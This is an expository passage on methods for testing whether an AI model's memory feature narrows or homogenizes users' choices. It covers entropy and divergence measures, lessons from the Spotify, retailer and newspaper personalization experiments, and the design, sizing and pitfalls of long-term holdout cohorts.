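The shortfall in measured entropy cancels completely between samples of equal size only if the number of categories stays the same. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) makes this point about samples of five answers from a language model, where the Miller–Madow correction leaves differences between steps unchanged unless the number of distinct answers changes. Suppose Ana goes from ten equally used categories to five, a true fall in entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69. With 20 choices a month, the expected shortfalls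 are 0.225 before the change and 0.10 after it, so the measured fall is about 0.57. Equal samples therefore understate this kind of narrowing, but they don't create a fall where there was none.

Equal sampling discards most of a heavy user's data and excludes anyone with fewer than 20 choices in a month. If memory affects how much people use the assistant, the excluded people will differ between the groups. Neither remedy accounts for related choices. Twenty requests about a single trip to Mexico contain less information about a person's range than twenty unrelated requests.

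### When categories resemble each other

Entropy depends only on the share of choices in each category, not on how similar the categories are. Suppose Ana cooks green curry, pho, lasagne and moussaka equally often in January, and green curry, pad thai, pho and bún chả equally often in December. Her entropy across dishes is ln 4 = 1.39 in both months, even though all of her December dinners are Southeast Asian.

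One alternative is to represent each choice as an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar items have similar lists, and average the distance between every pair of choices. If no choice is paired with itself, this average has no small-sample bias, so ten choices drawn at random give the same result on average as a hundred, but with more noise.

Kakiuchi, Toriumi and colleagues (2018), in *Influence of Selective Exposure to Viewing Contents Diversity*, used both kinds of measure on 891 viewers of a Japanese streaming service. They discarded each person's first day and next ten programs as a learning period, then compared ten early programs with the last ten. The two measures moved in opposite directions, and both changes were statistically significant. Viewing narrowed by average distance between programs, which fell from 0.506 to 0.475, but widened by entropy across 20 clusters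 of programs, which rose from 0.381 to 0.436.

Kakiuchi and colleagues explain that viewers chose programs from a larger number of broad areas, but the programs they chose within each area became more similar. When they divided the programs into more clusters, the rise in entropy became smaller. They prefer the broad view, which suits their question about social fragmentation. The fine view may matter more for an assistant's memory, since a stored preference for Thai food could narrow Ana's food choices without reducing the number of subjects she asks about. Researchers should choose the level of detail before they see the results, or report several.

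Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, combine the levels in a single measure. They arrange concepts in a tree, with specific concepts at the ends of the branches and broad groups nearer the root. For any two concepts u and v, they find the smallest branch that contains both. Their lineage diversity can be written as

D = 1 − ln( average of |T| / |T(u,v)| ) / ln |T|,

where |T| is the number of concepts in the whole tree, |T(u,v)| is the number in that smallest branch, and the average covers random pairs of the person's concepts. D is 1 if every pair is unrelated and 0 if all the concepts are identical.

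An example tree of eight dishes has a Southeast Asian half and a Mediterranean half. Each half contains two cuisines with two dishes each. Ana's four dishes each month form six pairs.

| Smallest branch containing both dishes | Dishes in it | 8 ÷ dishes | Pairs in January | Pairs in December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cuisine | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| One half of the tree | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Whole tree | 8 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

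The average ratio is 8/6 = 1.33 in January and 16/6 = 2.67 in December. Lineage diversity therefore falls from 0.86 to 0.53, while entropy across dishes stays the same.

This calculation leaves out pairs that match a dish with itself. Including them would lower the scores to 0.47 and 0.33, and scores for short lists would fall more than scores for long ones, which would bring back the problem of volume. The result also depends on the tree. Qiu and colleagues built theirs from more than five million concepts in chatbot conversations. If such a collection contains a lot about programming, the programming branch will be large, and two programming concepts will count as more different than two cooking concepts that are equally far apart in meaning.

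### From monthly scores to a trajectory

Once each person has a score for each month, a mixed-effects regression can estimate how the scores change. This is a regression that allows every person their own starting level and their own rate of change. For person i in month t,

H(i,t) = β0 + β1 M(i) + β2 t + β3 M(i) t + a(i) + s(i) t + e(i,t).

M(i) is 1 for people assigned to the memory group and 0 for everyone else, and t is 0 in the month before memory is switched on. β0 is the average starting entropy in the group without memory, and β1 is the difference in starting entropy between the groups, which should be close to zero under random assignment. β2 is the average monthly change in entropy in the group without memory. The terms a(i) and s(i) are person i's departures from the average level and slope, and e(i,t) is the remaining noise.

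The model needs a separate level for each person because people's ranges differ so much to begin with. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) found four main clusters of topics in the requests of one active user of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare AI models, and over 20 in another's. The model also needs a separate slope for each person because one person's monthly scores tend to drift together. Without s(i), it would count twelve months of Ana's drift as twelve separate pieces of evidence and give too small a margin of error.

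The treatment-by-time term, β3, measures the extra monthly change in entropy in the memory group. In the earlier example, the effective number fell from 8 to 6.5 over eleven months without memory and from 8 to 6 with it. Entropy therefore fell by 0.0189 a month without memory and 0.0262 with it, so β3 is −0.0073. This means memory lowers the effective number by about an extra 0.7 percent a month, or about 8 percent over the eleven months.

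β3 can be negative even when both groups' ranges are growing. If the range grows by 0.03 a month for people whose assistant has no memory and by 0.02 for people whose assistant has memory, β3 is −0.01. Memory would then be slowing that growth, which a before-and-after study would miss. But without random assignment, β3 shows only that the groups changed at different rates, and memory may not be the reason.

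The model also fits a straight line, so a one-time drop in the first week would look gradual. Adding a term for an immediate change when memory begins distinguishes a sudden drop from a gradual decline, provided the study has several measurements before and after that point.

β3 is also an average, so opposite changes in different people can cancel out, a possibility that Hicke and Tomlinson raise about their own results. If memory narrows some people and widens others, the slopes s(i) should vary more in the memory group. A researcher can test for this by estimating the spread separately in each group, though people with few choices have noisy scores, so a difference in volume between the groups could again be misleading.

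### Windows, classifiers and shorter messages

The length of the measurement window affects what the score means. Suppose Ana eats only Thai food for two months and then only Italian food for two months. Each monthly window gives an effective number of 1, while a four-month window gives 2. Short windows measure variety at a given time, whereas long windows also include changes of taste. Short windows also contain fewer choices, so their scores are more biased and noisier.

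Windows can instead cover a fixed number of choices, like the ten-program blocks that Kakiuchi and colleagues used. This makes the samples equal in size, but ten requests may cover one day for a heavy user and three months for a light one. For a trial of memory, a better compromise is probably to use calendar months and draw the same number of choices from each, because both groups then experience the same holidays and product updates.

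The classifier that labels the choices must also stay the same. In the study by Karnam and colleagues, GPT-4o's topic labels were 70 percent accurate in a check of 50 conversations. Random errors make a person look more varied than they are. Suppose a user asks about only one of ten topics, and a classifier mislabels 30 percent of the conversations, spreading its errors evenly over the other nine. The measured effective number of topics is 3.6 instead of 1. If the researcher switches halfway through to a classifier that mislabels only 10 percent, the measured number falls to 1.7, which looks like a large narrowing even though the user's choices have not changed.

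Researchers can avoid this by storing the conversations and labeling them all at the end with one fixed version of the classifier. If privacy rules require earlier deletion, they can keep a consented sample and relabel it with each new version to measure how the labels shift. They should also control what the classifier reads. Hicke and Tomlinson told theirs to judge a conversation's purpose from the user's request and not necessarily from the assistant's response. Otherwise, in a study of assistant memory, an assistant that mentions Ana's love of Thai food in every answer could lead the classifier to label her conversations as Thai regardless of what she asked for.

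Even a fixed classifier may perform differently if people write less. Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, gave 19 people an emotional-support chatbot with memory for 14 days. The number of sessions per day showed no reliable trend, but people's opening accounts of events became 3.4 percent shorter each day and their input per turn 4.3 percent shorter, for total declines of about 36 and 43 percent over the two weeks. Ratings of the chatbot's helpfulness rose slightly over the same period, so loss of interest alone doesn't explain the shorter messages.

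Interviews suggest that people had learned how the chatbot responded. One participant tried to "use as few words as possible", and another kept openings short because they expected follow-up questions anyway. The study had no group without memory, so it can't show whether memory caused the change. But a measure of the variety of words or concepts in people's messages would probably have recorded a sharp narrowing, and checking how often they used the chatbot would not have revealed the problem.

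Researchers can reduce this risk by recording message length and testing whether their result holds after adjusting for it. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* did this for its AI agents and still found that topic entropy fell. For people, this adjustment has the same weakness as adjusting for the number of requests, because memory may have shortened the messages. Researchers can avoid the problem by measuring Ana's dinners directly.

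## Measuring whether people become more alike

A record of Ana's dinners can show that her range has narrowed, but not whether she now eats more like her neighbours. Narrowing and homogenization can even move in opposite directions. Holtz and colleagues give the example of a platform with four users and four items. At first each user consumes a different item, but then a recommender system leads all four to consume the same two items. Each user's range has doubled, but they now all make the same choices. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* found this pattern in a model of online shopping, where recommendations introduced each shopper to new products, but often to the same ones as other shoppers.

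### Splitting a group's variety in two

The range of a whole group's choices has two sources: the variety within each person's choices and the differences between people. If every person counts equally,

H(pool) = average of H(i) + JSD,

where H(i) is person i's choice entropy and H(pool) is the entropy of the group's average shares. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far people's shares differ from the group's average:

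JSD = average over people of Σ p(i,k) ln( p(i,k) / q(k) ).

Here p(i,k) is the share of person i's choices in category k, and q(k) is the average of those shares across people. Splitting the logarithm into ln p(i,k) − ln q(k) turns the right-hand side into H(pool) minus the average of H(i), so the identity is exact.

Taking exponentials turns the sum into a product, so the pool's effective number of options equals the typical person's effective number multiplied by exp(JSD). That multiplier is 1 if everyone has the same shares, and 4 if four people have no choices in common.

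| Four users | Typical person's effective number | exp(JSD) | Pool's effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A), (B), (C), (D) | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| All change to (AB) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| | | | |
| All four choose (ABCD) | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Change to (AB), (AB), (CD), (CD) | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The lower half of the table shows people narrowing their range and becoming less alike. Four neighbours who each cooked four cuisines now cook two each, and one pair shares no cuisine with the other. The group as a whole still cooks the same cuisines as before, so a supermarket's total sales would not show the change.

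The identity holds only if the pool gives each person the same weight. If a researcher adds up all requests, someone who makes 300 a month counts ten times as much as someone who makes 30, so the pool can change because one user became busier.

When choices lie on a scale, such as price or spiciness, variance can replace entropy. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (2024) measures diversity within users as the average of each user's variance, and diversity between users as the variance of the users' averages. These also add up to the variance of the pooled choices when users count equally. But two people can have the same average and eat quite different things, so the between-user measure can miss differences that JSD would detect.

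Small samples make measured personal entropy too low and JSD too high. Suppose 1,000 people all choose equally among ten cuisines, so their true JSD is zero. With 20 choices each, their measured personal entropies average about 2.04, while the entropy of all 20,000 choices pooled is close to the correct 2.30. The measured JSD is the difference, 0.26. With 100 choices each, it would be below 0.05. If memory led people to use an assistant more, they could therefore seem to become more alike only because their samples had grown. Drawing the same number of choices from each person removes most of this error.

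### The Spotify experiment

The podcast experiment by Holtz and colleagues, which compared personalized suggestions with popular ones, measured both kinds of change in real people. For two weeks in spring 2019, Spotify showed a shelf of ten podcasts near the top of its app's home page. A neural network chose the treatment group's podcasts, based mainly on each person's music listening.

People given personalized suggestions played 28.90 percent more podcasts. Among those who played at least one, entropy, a measure of the variety in each person's listening, was 11.5 percent lower. An index of the differences between listeners was 5.96 percent higher. These figures suggest that personalization narrowed individual listeners' range and made listeners less alike.

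The entropy figure isn't strictly causal, because the extra listeners whom personalization attracted could account for the whole gap. The treatment group had about 136 listeners for every 100 in a control group of the same size. Average entropy was about 0.62 among control listeners and 0.55 among treatment listeners. If personalization changed nothing for the 100 people who would have listened anyway, their average would stay at 0.62, and the 36 extra listeners would need to average only about 0.35 to produce the whole fall. That is plausible for people trying podcasts for the first time. Someone who plays a single podcast with one category tag scores 0, and someone who plays one with two tags scores 0.69, so an even mix would average 0.35.

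Comparing only the people who listened is an error called selecting on an outcome of the treatment. But Holtz and colleagues estimated a fall of 0.07 for people who would have listened under either system, which is almost the same as the raw gap. That suggests the narrowing was real, if their adjustment for the extra listeners was adequate.

They made no such estimate for the differences between listeners, though the 5.96 percent figure also covers only people who played something. The figure also isn't fully separate evidence, because narrowing alone can raise the index. The index compares each person's mix of categories with the average mix, and someone who plays only one category is usually further from that average than someone who plays several. Similarly, JSD must rise if personal entropy falls and the pool stays the same.

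A study of memory could easily make the same error by analyzing only people who still use the assistant after a year. Suppose memory leads people with a few routine requests to keep an assistant they would otherwise have dropped. The average range among active users would then be lower in the memory group, even if memory hadn't changed anyone's range.

Holtz and colleagues also looked for changes in what people sought out themselves. Among people who played podcasts from outside the home page, such as through search or their own library, entropy was 3.31 percent lower in the treatment group, compared with 17.70 percent lower for plays from the home page. They took the smaller drop as a sign that recommendations might affect people's preferences. But Spotify hid the shelf as soon as someone played or followed a podcast, so a listener who enjoyed a suggestion had to find later episodes another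 way. The smaller drop could come from people returning to shows they had found on the shelf.

The long-term results suggest no lasting change in taste. Holtz and colleagues followed the same people from May 3 to July 17, and the effects on listening, personal entropy and differences between listeners shrank quickly, in some cases to nothing. The first weeks are the most informative, because Spotify gave everyone the personalized shelf in late May, which would have reduced any remaining gap. The treatment was also brief, and Spotify didn't update the suggestions during the experiment, so people's choices didn't shape later suggestions. A year with an assistant that learns from each conversation could have a more lasting effect.

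### Two experiments with different results

Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, found roughly the reverse pattern. They analyzed a two-week experiment from August 2013 on the Canadian website of a large retailer, with 1,138,238 visitors and 82,290 products. One group saw products that other people had viewed along with the current one, another saw products that people had bought with it, and the control group saw no recommendations.

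Lee and Hosanagar measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all products sell equally and approaches 1 as a few products take all the sales. The coefficient for the pool of all buyers rose with both kinds of recommendation. With purchase-based recommendations, the five best-selling subcategories took 14.5 percent of sales, compared with 10.0 percent in the control group. But individual shoppers showed no consistent narrowing. Among people who bought films, each person's purchases became more varied while the pool became more concentrated. If the pool's range shrinks and each person's doesn't, people's purchases must have become more alike. Lee and Hosanagar explain that recommendations led shoppers to new kinds of product, but led similar shoppers to the same ones.

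Lee and Hosanagar's evidence about individuals is much weaker than their evidence about the pool. Only 16,774 visitors bought anything, and most of those bought one item, so there was little variety to measure. They got similar results when they analyzed only people who bought more than one item. But recommendations can affect how many items people buy, so this check also selects on an outcome of the treatment.

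The Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten tested a milder form of personalization for 34 days from November 2023. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for about 56,000 subscribers who used the newspaper's mobile app. For the control group, software ranked articles by popularity, recency and past performance. For the treatment group, a prediction of each reader's interest made up 20 percent of the ranking score.

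Personalization spread the newspaper's readers across more articles. On an average day, treatment readers opened 229 different articles between them, compared with 128 in the control group. The Gini coefficient of clicks across sections such as culture and sport fell slightly, from 0.552 to 0.542. Popular articles also made up a smaller share of what people read.

But Holzleitner and colleagues calculated the spread across sections from everyone's clicks together, so that measure doesn't show whether each reader's range broadened. If four readers who all read politics and sport each switch to a different single section, their combined range doubles while each person's halves. The average reader clicked on about 12 articles in both groups, so the much larger number of different articles came mostly from people reading different things rather than from each person reading more. The researchers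 also left out subscribers who never clicked, though personalization could have affected who clicked.

### Why the results differ

The results of the three experiments are more consistent than their headlines suggest. Pooled listening at Spotify became less concentrated, with the Gini coefficient across the 1,000 most played podcasts falling from 0.692 to 0.642. Pooled reading at Aftenposten also became less concentrated. The retailer's experiment was the only one in which pooled behavior became more concentrated, and it was also the only one whose control group saw no recommendations at all.

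That difference in baseline probably matters a great deal. Spotify and Aftenposten compared personal suggestions with the same suggestions shown to many people. A shared list draws people towards the same items, so replacing it with personal lists should let their choices diverge. The retailer compared recommendations with no recommendations, so its recommendations added a common influence on shoppers who would otherwise have browsed on their own.

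A trial of an assistant's memory resembles the Spotify experiment in this respect, because the control group still has an assistant, which may give many people similar answers. Memory could therefore increase the differences between people even if both groups have become more alike than people who use no assistant. When Matz and colleagues had AI agents choose for people, the generic agent made people's choices far less distinctive, while the personalized agent made them more distinctive. To find out whether assistants themselves make people more alike, a trial would also need a group without an assistant.

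The algorithm also matters. The retailer's system could recommend only products that people had already viewed or bought together, which favors products with a long record of sales. Spotify's network used people's music listening, which varies a lot from person to person. In simulations of online shopping, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) found that one algorithm raised the average similarity between shoppers by 110 percent when they chose only from its recommendations. With another, the pool was about as varied as it was without recommendations.

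The same algorithm can also have different effects on different products. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated two years of choices with eight algorithms, starting from real data on Amazon purchases and Last.fm music listening. With three of the algorithms, the average overlap between two people's Amazon purchases more than doubled as the use of recommendations went from none to full. On Last.fm, which had many more items to choose from, overlap rose by at most about 15 percent.

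Gini coefficients can give opposite results depending on which items they cover. Barlacchi and colleagues calculate each person's coefficient only across items that person has already chosen, while Lee and Hosanagar include every item on the site. Suppose Ana has six cuisines to choose from and eats only Thai food for a month. Her coefficient is 0 across the cuisines she ate, which indicates perfectly even choices, but 0.83 across all six. The version limited to past choices measures how evenly a person chooses among those items, so it can miss the most extreme narrowing.

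The timing of the comparison can also reverse the result. At the end of the simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues, people who relied more on recommendations generally had more varied choices. But variety fell from month to month within each simulation, so Barlacchi and colleagues call the apparent widening illusory. However, variety fell at every level of reliance, and the levels started at zero. If simulated people who ignored recommendations narrowed too, the fall over time isn't the effect of recommendations. The counterfactual for a person in month 24 is the same person in month 24 without recommendations. By that comparison, recommendations generally widened people's choices, at least by this measure of evenness.

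### What a study of memory should report

A trial of memory should report average personal entropy, JSD and pooled entropy for each randomized group, using the same categories, the same period and the same number of choices per person. Any two of these measures determine the third, but reporting all three lets readers check the calculation. The trial should also report how many choices people made and how many people made none. People with no recorded choices have no shares to compare, so they drop out of JSD. Researchers can largely avoid that problem by measuring something that nearly everyone does with or without an assistant, such as eating dinner.

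JSD gives one number for a whole group, so its margin of error can't be calculated from the spread of individual scores in the usual way. A permutation test, which Lee and Hosanagar used for the same problem with their pooled measure, also works for JSD. They shuffled people between treatment and control 1,000 times and counted how often chance alone produced a gap as large as the real one.

The table shows what each combination of results would mean, with both changes measured against the control group at the same date.

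| Each person's range | Differences between people | Pool's range | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Larger | Could go either way | People settle into separate habits |
| Smaller | Smaller | Smaller | People converge on the same few options |
| Larger | Smaller | Could go either way | People discover the same new options |
| Larger | Larger | Larger | People explore in different directions |

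Only the first two rows count as narrowing. If an assistant kept returning to each user's stored preferences, we would expect separate habits, with Ana getting more Thai food and her neighbour more Italian. Stored preferences would explain convergence on the same few options less well, because they differ from person to person. Such convergence might happen, for example, because memory made the assistant more convenient, so people asked it more often and received the same popular suggestions.

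If each person's range grew while the differences between people shrank, the assistant might be using memory to avoid repeating suggestions to each person while still giving everyone much the same ones. Growth in both would suggest that it was using its memory of each person to find new things that suited them.

JSD can also rise while people become more alike within smaller groups. If an assistant in effect sorts its users into a few types, such as "vegetarian" or "likes spicy food", and suggests the same dishes to everyone of one type, differences between types would grow while differences within each type shrank. Researchers can detect this by splitting JSD again, into between-type and within-type parts. They should define the types from what people chose before memory was switched on, because memory could affect any later grouping.

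## Holdout cohorts: keeping a random group without memory

A trial of an assistant's memory feature could use a holdout cohort, a random group that goes without the feature long after everyone else has it. Companies already keep such groups for other purposes. Bing kept 10 percent of eligible users out of all its experiments and changed the group once a year, according to *A/B Testing at Scale* (Dmitriev, 2016), a talk about experiments at Microsoft. In *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing* (2026), 10 percent of about 8.8 million inactive app users kept getting ordinary messages while AI agents assembled personalized ones for the rest.

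### Running the trial

The company draws the holdout before launch, because anyone drawn later may already have used memory. Companies commonly use a hash function to turn each user's ID into an effectively random number, then hold out everyone whose number falls in a chosen range. The same ID always gives the same number, so users stay in their group as long as they keep their account.

For the holdout, the company then disables everything that carries information from one conversation to the next: saved facts, the background profile and search of past chats. Both groups keep the same model, price and usage limits. Custom instructions can stay if both groups have them. Researchers record the same outcomes for both groups over the same months, starting before launch if possible.

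At the end of the study, researchers compare people by the group the software assigned them to, whether or not they used memory. Statisticians call this an intention-to-treat analysis. If Ana is in the memory group and turns memory off in March, she still counts in that group in December. Moving her to the holdout would add someone who cared enough to open the settings, and the groups would no longer be similar on average. Such cases are bound to arise because ChatGPT users can turn memory off at any time (OpenAI, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, 2024).

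The disadvantage is that people in the memory group who don't use memory dilute the measured effect. Suppose memory lowers choice entropy by 0.10 nats in people who use it, and 70 percent of the memory group do. The difference between the groups is then 0.07 nats, which is the average effect of offering memory. Dividing by 0.70 gives the effect on people who use memory, provided the offer has no effect on people who don't.

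Some experiments randomize sessions or individual memories instead of people. In *MemUse* (2026), users averaged 46.8 sessions over four months, and the software randomly rotated each user through several memory conditions. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) proposes randomizing whether an assistant retrieves a stored memory. These designs can show how memory changes a conversation, but not what a year with memory does to a person, because everyone's habits develop under a mixture of conditions. *Tailored to you* (2026) kept a randomly assigned group without memory, but only for five days.

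### Nine years without ads

Facebook has shown that a holdout can last. In 2013 it began withholding ads from the news feeds of a random 0.5 percent of its users. Kellogg Insight's *Everyone Hates Ads on Social Media. Or Do They?* (2026) puts the group at roughly 14.5 million people.

*The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) compared how much 53,083 users with and without ads valued Facebook about nine years into the experiment. The researchers offered each user a random amount between $5 and $100 to deactivate their account for a month, and said that some of those who accepted would be paid. From the share who refused each amount, they estimated a median value of $31.95 for users without ads and $31.04 for users with them. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the survey would probably have detected a gap of more than $3.18.

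However, users with ads spent 9.4 percent less time on Facebook. A memory holdout could similarly show no difference in satisfaction while people's choices narrowed, so researchers have to measure the range of choices directly.

Because the experiment ran for a long time, Brynjolfsson and colleagues could divide respondents into thirds by time on Facebook. They found no significant effect of ads in any third. People who joined early differ from people who joined late, but each third contains users randomly assigned to see ads or not, so the comparison within each third is fair. Researchers could use the same method to see whether memory's effect is larger after three years than after one. A two-week test would mostly capture first reactions, when the assistant has stored little about anyone.

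Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that the software assigns users when they join, so people in the no-ads group have never seen ads in their feeds. But the median respondent had been a member for more than 11 years, longer than the experiment had been running, so at least half joined before it began, and some may have seen ads in their first years. A memory holdout should record who joined before launch. Existing users can supply a baseline measurement, and new users can show what happens to people who have never used the assistant under other conditions.

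### How many people it takes

The smallest difference between two groups that a trial can reliably detect is

d = 2.8 × SD × √(2/n),

where n is the number of people in each group and SD is the standard deviation of their scores. SD × √(2/n) is the standard error, the typical size of a difference that arises by chance. The 2.8 is the sum of two numbers. A result must be 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant at the usual 5 percent level, and a further 0.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of reaching that threshold. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the same multiplier to get their $3.18.

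Suppose people's choice entropy has a standard deviation of 0.6 nats. With 380 people in each group, the smallest detectable difference, d, is 2.8 × 0.6 × √(2/380), or about 0.12 nats, which corresponds to 11 percent fewer effective options. With 50,000 in each group, d is about 0.01 nats, or 1 percent fewer.

Adjusting for each person's baseline score in a regression makes the trial more sensitive. If the correlation between the baseline and December scores is r, the adjustment reduces the standard deviation from SD to SD × √(1 − r²). With r = 0.7, the standard deviation falls from 0.6 to 0.43, and the trial needs about half as many people for the same sensitivity.

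| People in each group | Smallest detectable fall in effective options | With a baseline correlated at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 380 | 11% | 8% |
| 5,000 | 3% | 2% |
| 50,000 | 1% | 0.8% |

The baseline has to be measured before launch, since memory could already have affected a later one. Microsoft calls its version of baseline adjustment CUPED, and Dmitriev said the company took about two years to implement it correctly.

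The number of people a trial needs depends on how much they rely on the assistant. In the earlier example of Ana's year, memory reduced her effective number of dinner options from 6.5 to 6, a difference of 0.08 nats. Detecting an average effect that large without a baseline would take about 880 people per group. If only half of the memory group used the feature, the average effect would halve and the trial would need about 3,500 per group. But when Ana let the assistant decide only 15 percent of her dinners, her effective number of options fell from 5 to 4.97, and detecting that difference would take about 156,000 people per group.

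A company could easily reach such numbers, and its groups needn't be equal. With unequal groups, √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) replaces √(2/n), so the size of the smaller group limits how small a difference the study can detect. Comparing a holdout of 50,000 with many millions of other users could detect a difference of about 0.0075 nats, somewhat smaller than two groups of 50,000 could detect.

Running the trial longer is a poor substitute for including more people. Extra months make each person's score less noisy by adding more choices, but they don't reduce the real differences between people. Dmitriev similarly warns that the margin of error for sessions per user, a measure of how often people return to Bing, doesn't shrink in the usual way as an experiment goes on.

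### When people leave

Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, but a year later some people will have stopped using the assistant. In *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016) discuss four problems from their experience at Microsoft: unstable cookies, survivorship bias, selection bias and perceived trends. They warn that these problems may affect the results more than the feature being tested does. In his talk, Dmitriev added that users who stay to the end of a long experiment are very different from the average user.

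If equal numbers of similar people leave both groups, the comparison remains fair for those who stay. But memory itself may affect who leaves. Suppose a company assigns 1,000 people to each group, and after a year 880 of the memory group and 800 of the holdout still use the assistant. Their average entropy is 1.70 nats with memory and 1.75 without it. Memory may have narrowed people by 0.05 nats, but about 80 of the 880 may also have stayed only because of memory. If their ranges are small, they could account for the whole gap, as the extra podcast listeners could have at Spotify.

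Nobody can identify those 80, but researchers can calculate how much they could distort the result. The economist David Lee published a method for this in 2009, which *Partial Identification under Stratified Randomization* (2026) calls "especially influential". As *Correcting Attrition Bias using Changes-in-Changes* (2022) explains, the 800 people left in the holdout would all have stayed in either group. The 880 left in the memory group include both people like these and others who stayed because of memory, and the difference in departure rates gives the proportion of each.

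Researchers therefore remove the 80 highest scores from the memory group and recalculate its average, then put them back and remove the 80 lowest. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6, each removal moves the average by about 0.11. The effect on people who would have stayed with or without memory then lies between −0.16 and +0.06 nats, so memory may have widened their range.

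A larger trial wouldn't solve this, because the uncertainty comes from not knowing who the extra people are. Keeping departure rates similar would help much more. If 81 percent of the memory group and 80 percent of the holdout had stayed, with the same averages, the bounds would be about −0.07 and −0.03. In a trial large enough to make chance unimportant, that would be good evidence of narrowing.

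*Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) states that the method assumes the treatment moves everyone's decision to stay in the same direction. Memory might violate this assumption by keeping people who find it convenient and driving away people who find it intrusive. The two groups could then lose users at the same rate but differ greatly in who left, and these bounds would not reveal the difference.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues faced this problem in two forms. People may have left Facebook because of ads, and users who saw ads were less likely to complete the survey, by 2.4 percent to 3.1 percent. They reweighted the answers so that the respondents resembled Facebook's users. They also found that the median length of membership in the two groups differed by only 11 days. They then added enough imaginary long-standing members to the no-ads group to remove that gap, first assigning all of them the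 lowest valuation and then the highest. The difference between the groups remained nonsignificant both times.

Researchers running a memory trial could avoid much of the problem by following up with people who leave. Ana's conversation logs end when she stops using the assistant, but a researcher can still ask her what she cooked for dinner. However, people drop out of recruited samples too.

An effect can also appear to grow over a long trial when it isn't growing. If researchers plot the average difference between the groups over all the data so far, each point shares most of its data with the point before, so an early fluctuation can fade slowly and look like a trend. Separate monthly estimates avoid this, provided they cover the same people each month.

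### When the groups mix

A holdout measures the full effect of memory only if one group has memory and the other doesn't. Several things can undermine this separation, and most make the effect look smaller than it is.

One person may have several accounts. Coey and Bailey (2016), in *People and Cookies*, studied advertising experiments that assigned treatment to cookies, the small files websites use to recognize a browser, so the same person could have cookies in both groups. Using Facebook's data on which cookies belonged to whom, they found that such experiments understated the effect of ads on a person by a factor of about three and needed two to three times as many people. Microsoft advises using cookie-based IDs only for short experiments, because users who clear their cookies can land in the other group.

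Assistant accounts usually last longer than cookies, but Coey and Bailey note that the same problem affects accounts and email addresses. If Ana has memory in her personal account but not in her work account, both accounts influence what she eats. If each account with memory adds equally to the effect, comparing accounts would show half the effect of giving her memory in both. The company can reduce this error by assigning linked accounts to the same group. Shared accounts cause a different problem. If Ana shares an account with her partner, the account's range doesn't measure either person's own range.

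People in the holdout can also get memory from a competitor's assistant. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) describes a tool that Google launched in March 2026 for moving memories from other assistants into Gemini. Suppose 90 percent of the memory group and 30 percent of the holdout use some assistant with memory. An effect of 0.10 nats on users of memory would then appear as a difference of 0.06 nats between the groups, and the trial would need almost three times as many people to detect it. The company's logs wouldn't include use of other assistants, so researchers would have to ask a sample of both groups about it.

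Users also influence each other. If Ana cooks more Thai food because of her assistant's memory, her partner eats more of it too, even if he is in the holdout. Dmitriev gives the example of a Facebook experiment that reduced the number of positive posts some users saw. Those users then wrote fewer positive posts themselves, which affected their friends in both groups. Assigning whole households to the same group would handle cases like Ana's. Accounting for wider social influence might require assigning whole towns or countries, which leaves far fewer independent units to compare.

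Memory can also affect the holdout group less visibly, through training. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes a platform with two recommendation algorithms, one of which favors recent content. Users of that algorithm produce a lot of data about recent content, and training on this data changes the other algorithm's recommendations too. An assistant's developer might train its next model on conversations in which memory had steered people towards familiar dishes. The new model could then suggest those dishes to the holdout group as well. With only 0.5 percent of users held out, almost all of the training data would come from users whose assistant has memory.

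The developer could train a separate model on each group's conversations, but *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) describes such full separation as often infeasible. It proposes instead estimating how likely each piece of data is to have come from each group, then using those probabilities to weight the data when training each group's model. This would probably work poorly for a tiny holdout, which supplies little data of its own. More simply, the developer could exclude both groups' conversations from training, but it would then have to limit the memory group to a sample of users, and other users' conversations would still shape the model.

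Even a well-run holdout shows only what happens to people who lack memory while nearly everyone else has it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues make the same point about ads, noting that prices and the available products might also change if Facebook removed ads for everyone. If memory changes which recipes people publish or which restaurants survive, both groups experience the change, so comparing them won't reveal it.

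### Who could run one

No assistant developer appears to have disclosed keeping a random group of users without memory. The nearest public example is the launch of ChatGPT's memory in February 2024, which began with "a small portion" of users, according to Campus Technology's *ChatGPT Piloting Selective 'Memory' Feature* (2024). The article doesn't say whether OpenAI chose them at random. In June 2025, OpenAI gave free users a lighter version of its improved memory than it gave paying users, but the two groups also differ in other ways.

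Developers could run a holdout with little new technology. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a forum post, notes that OpenAI has bought Statsig, which makes software for online experiments. The greater difficulties are keeping an old version of the product working and withholding a feature that people may want. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts, most from technology companies, who said that companies tend to reserve dedicated long-term holdouts for their most important changes. Typical experiments last between three days and three months.

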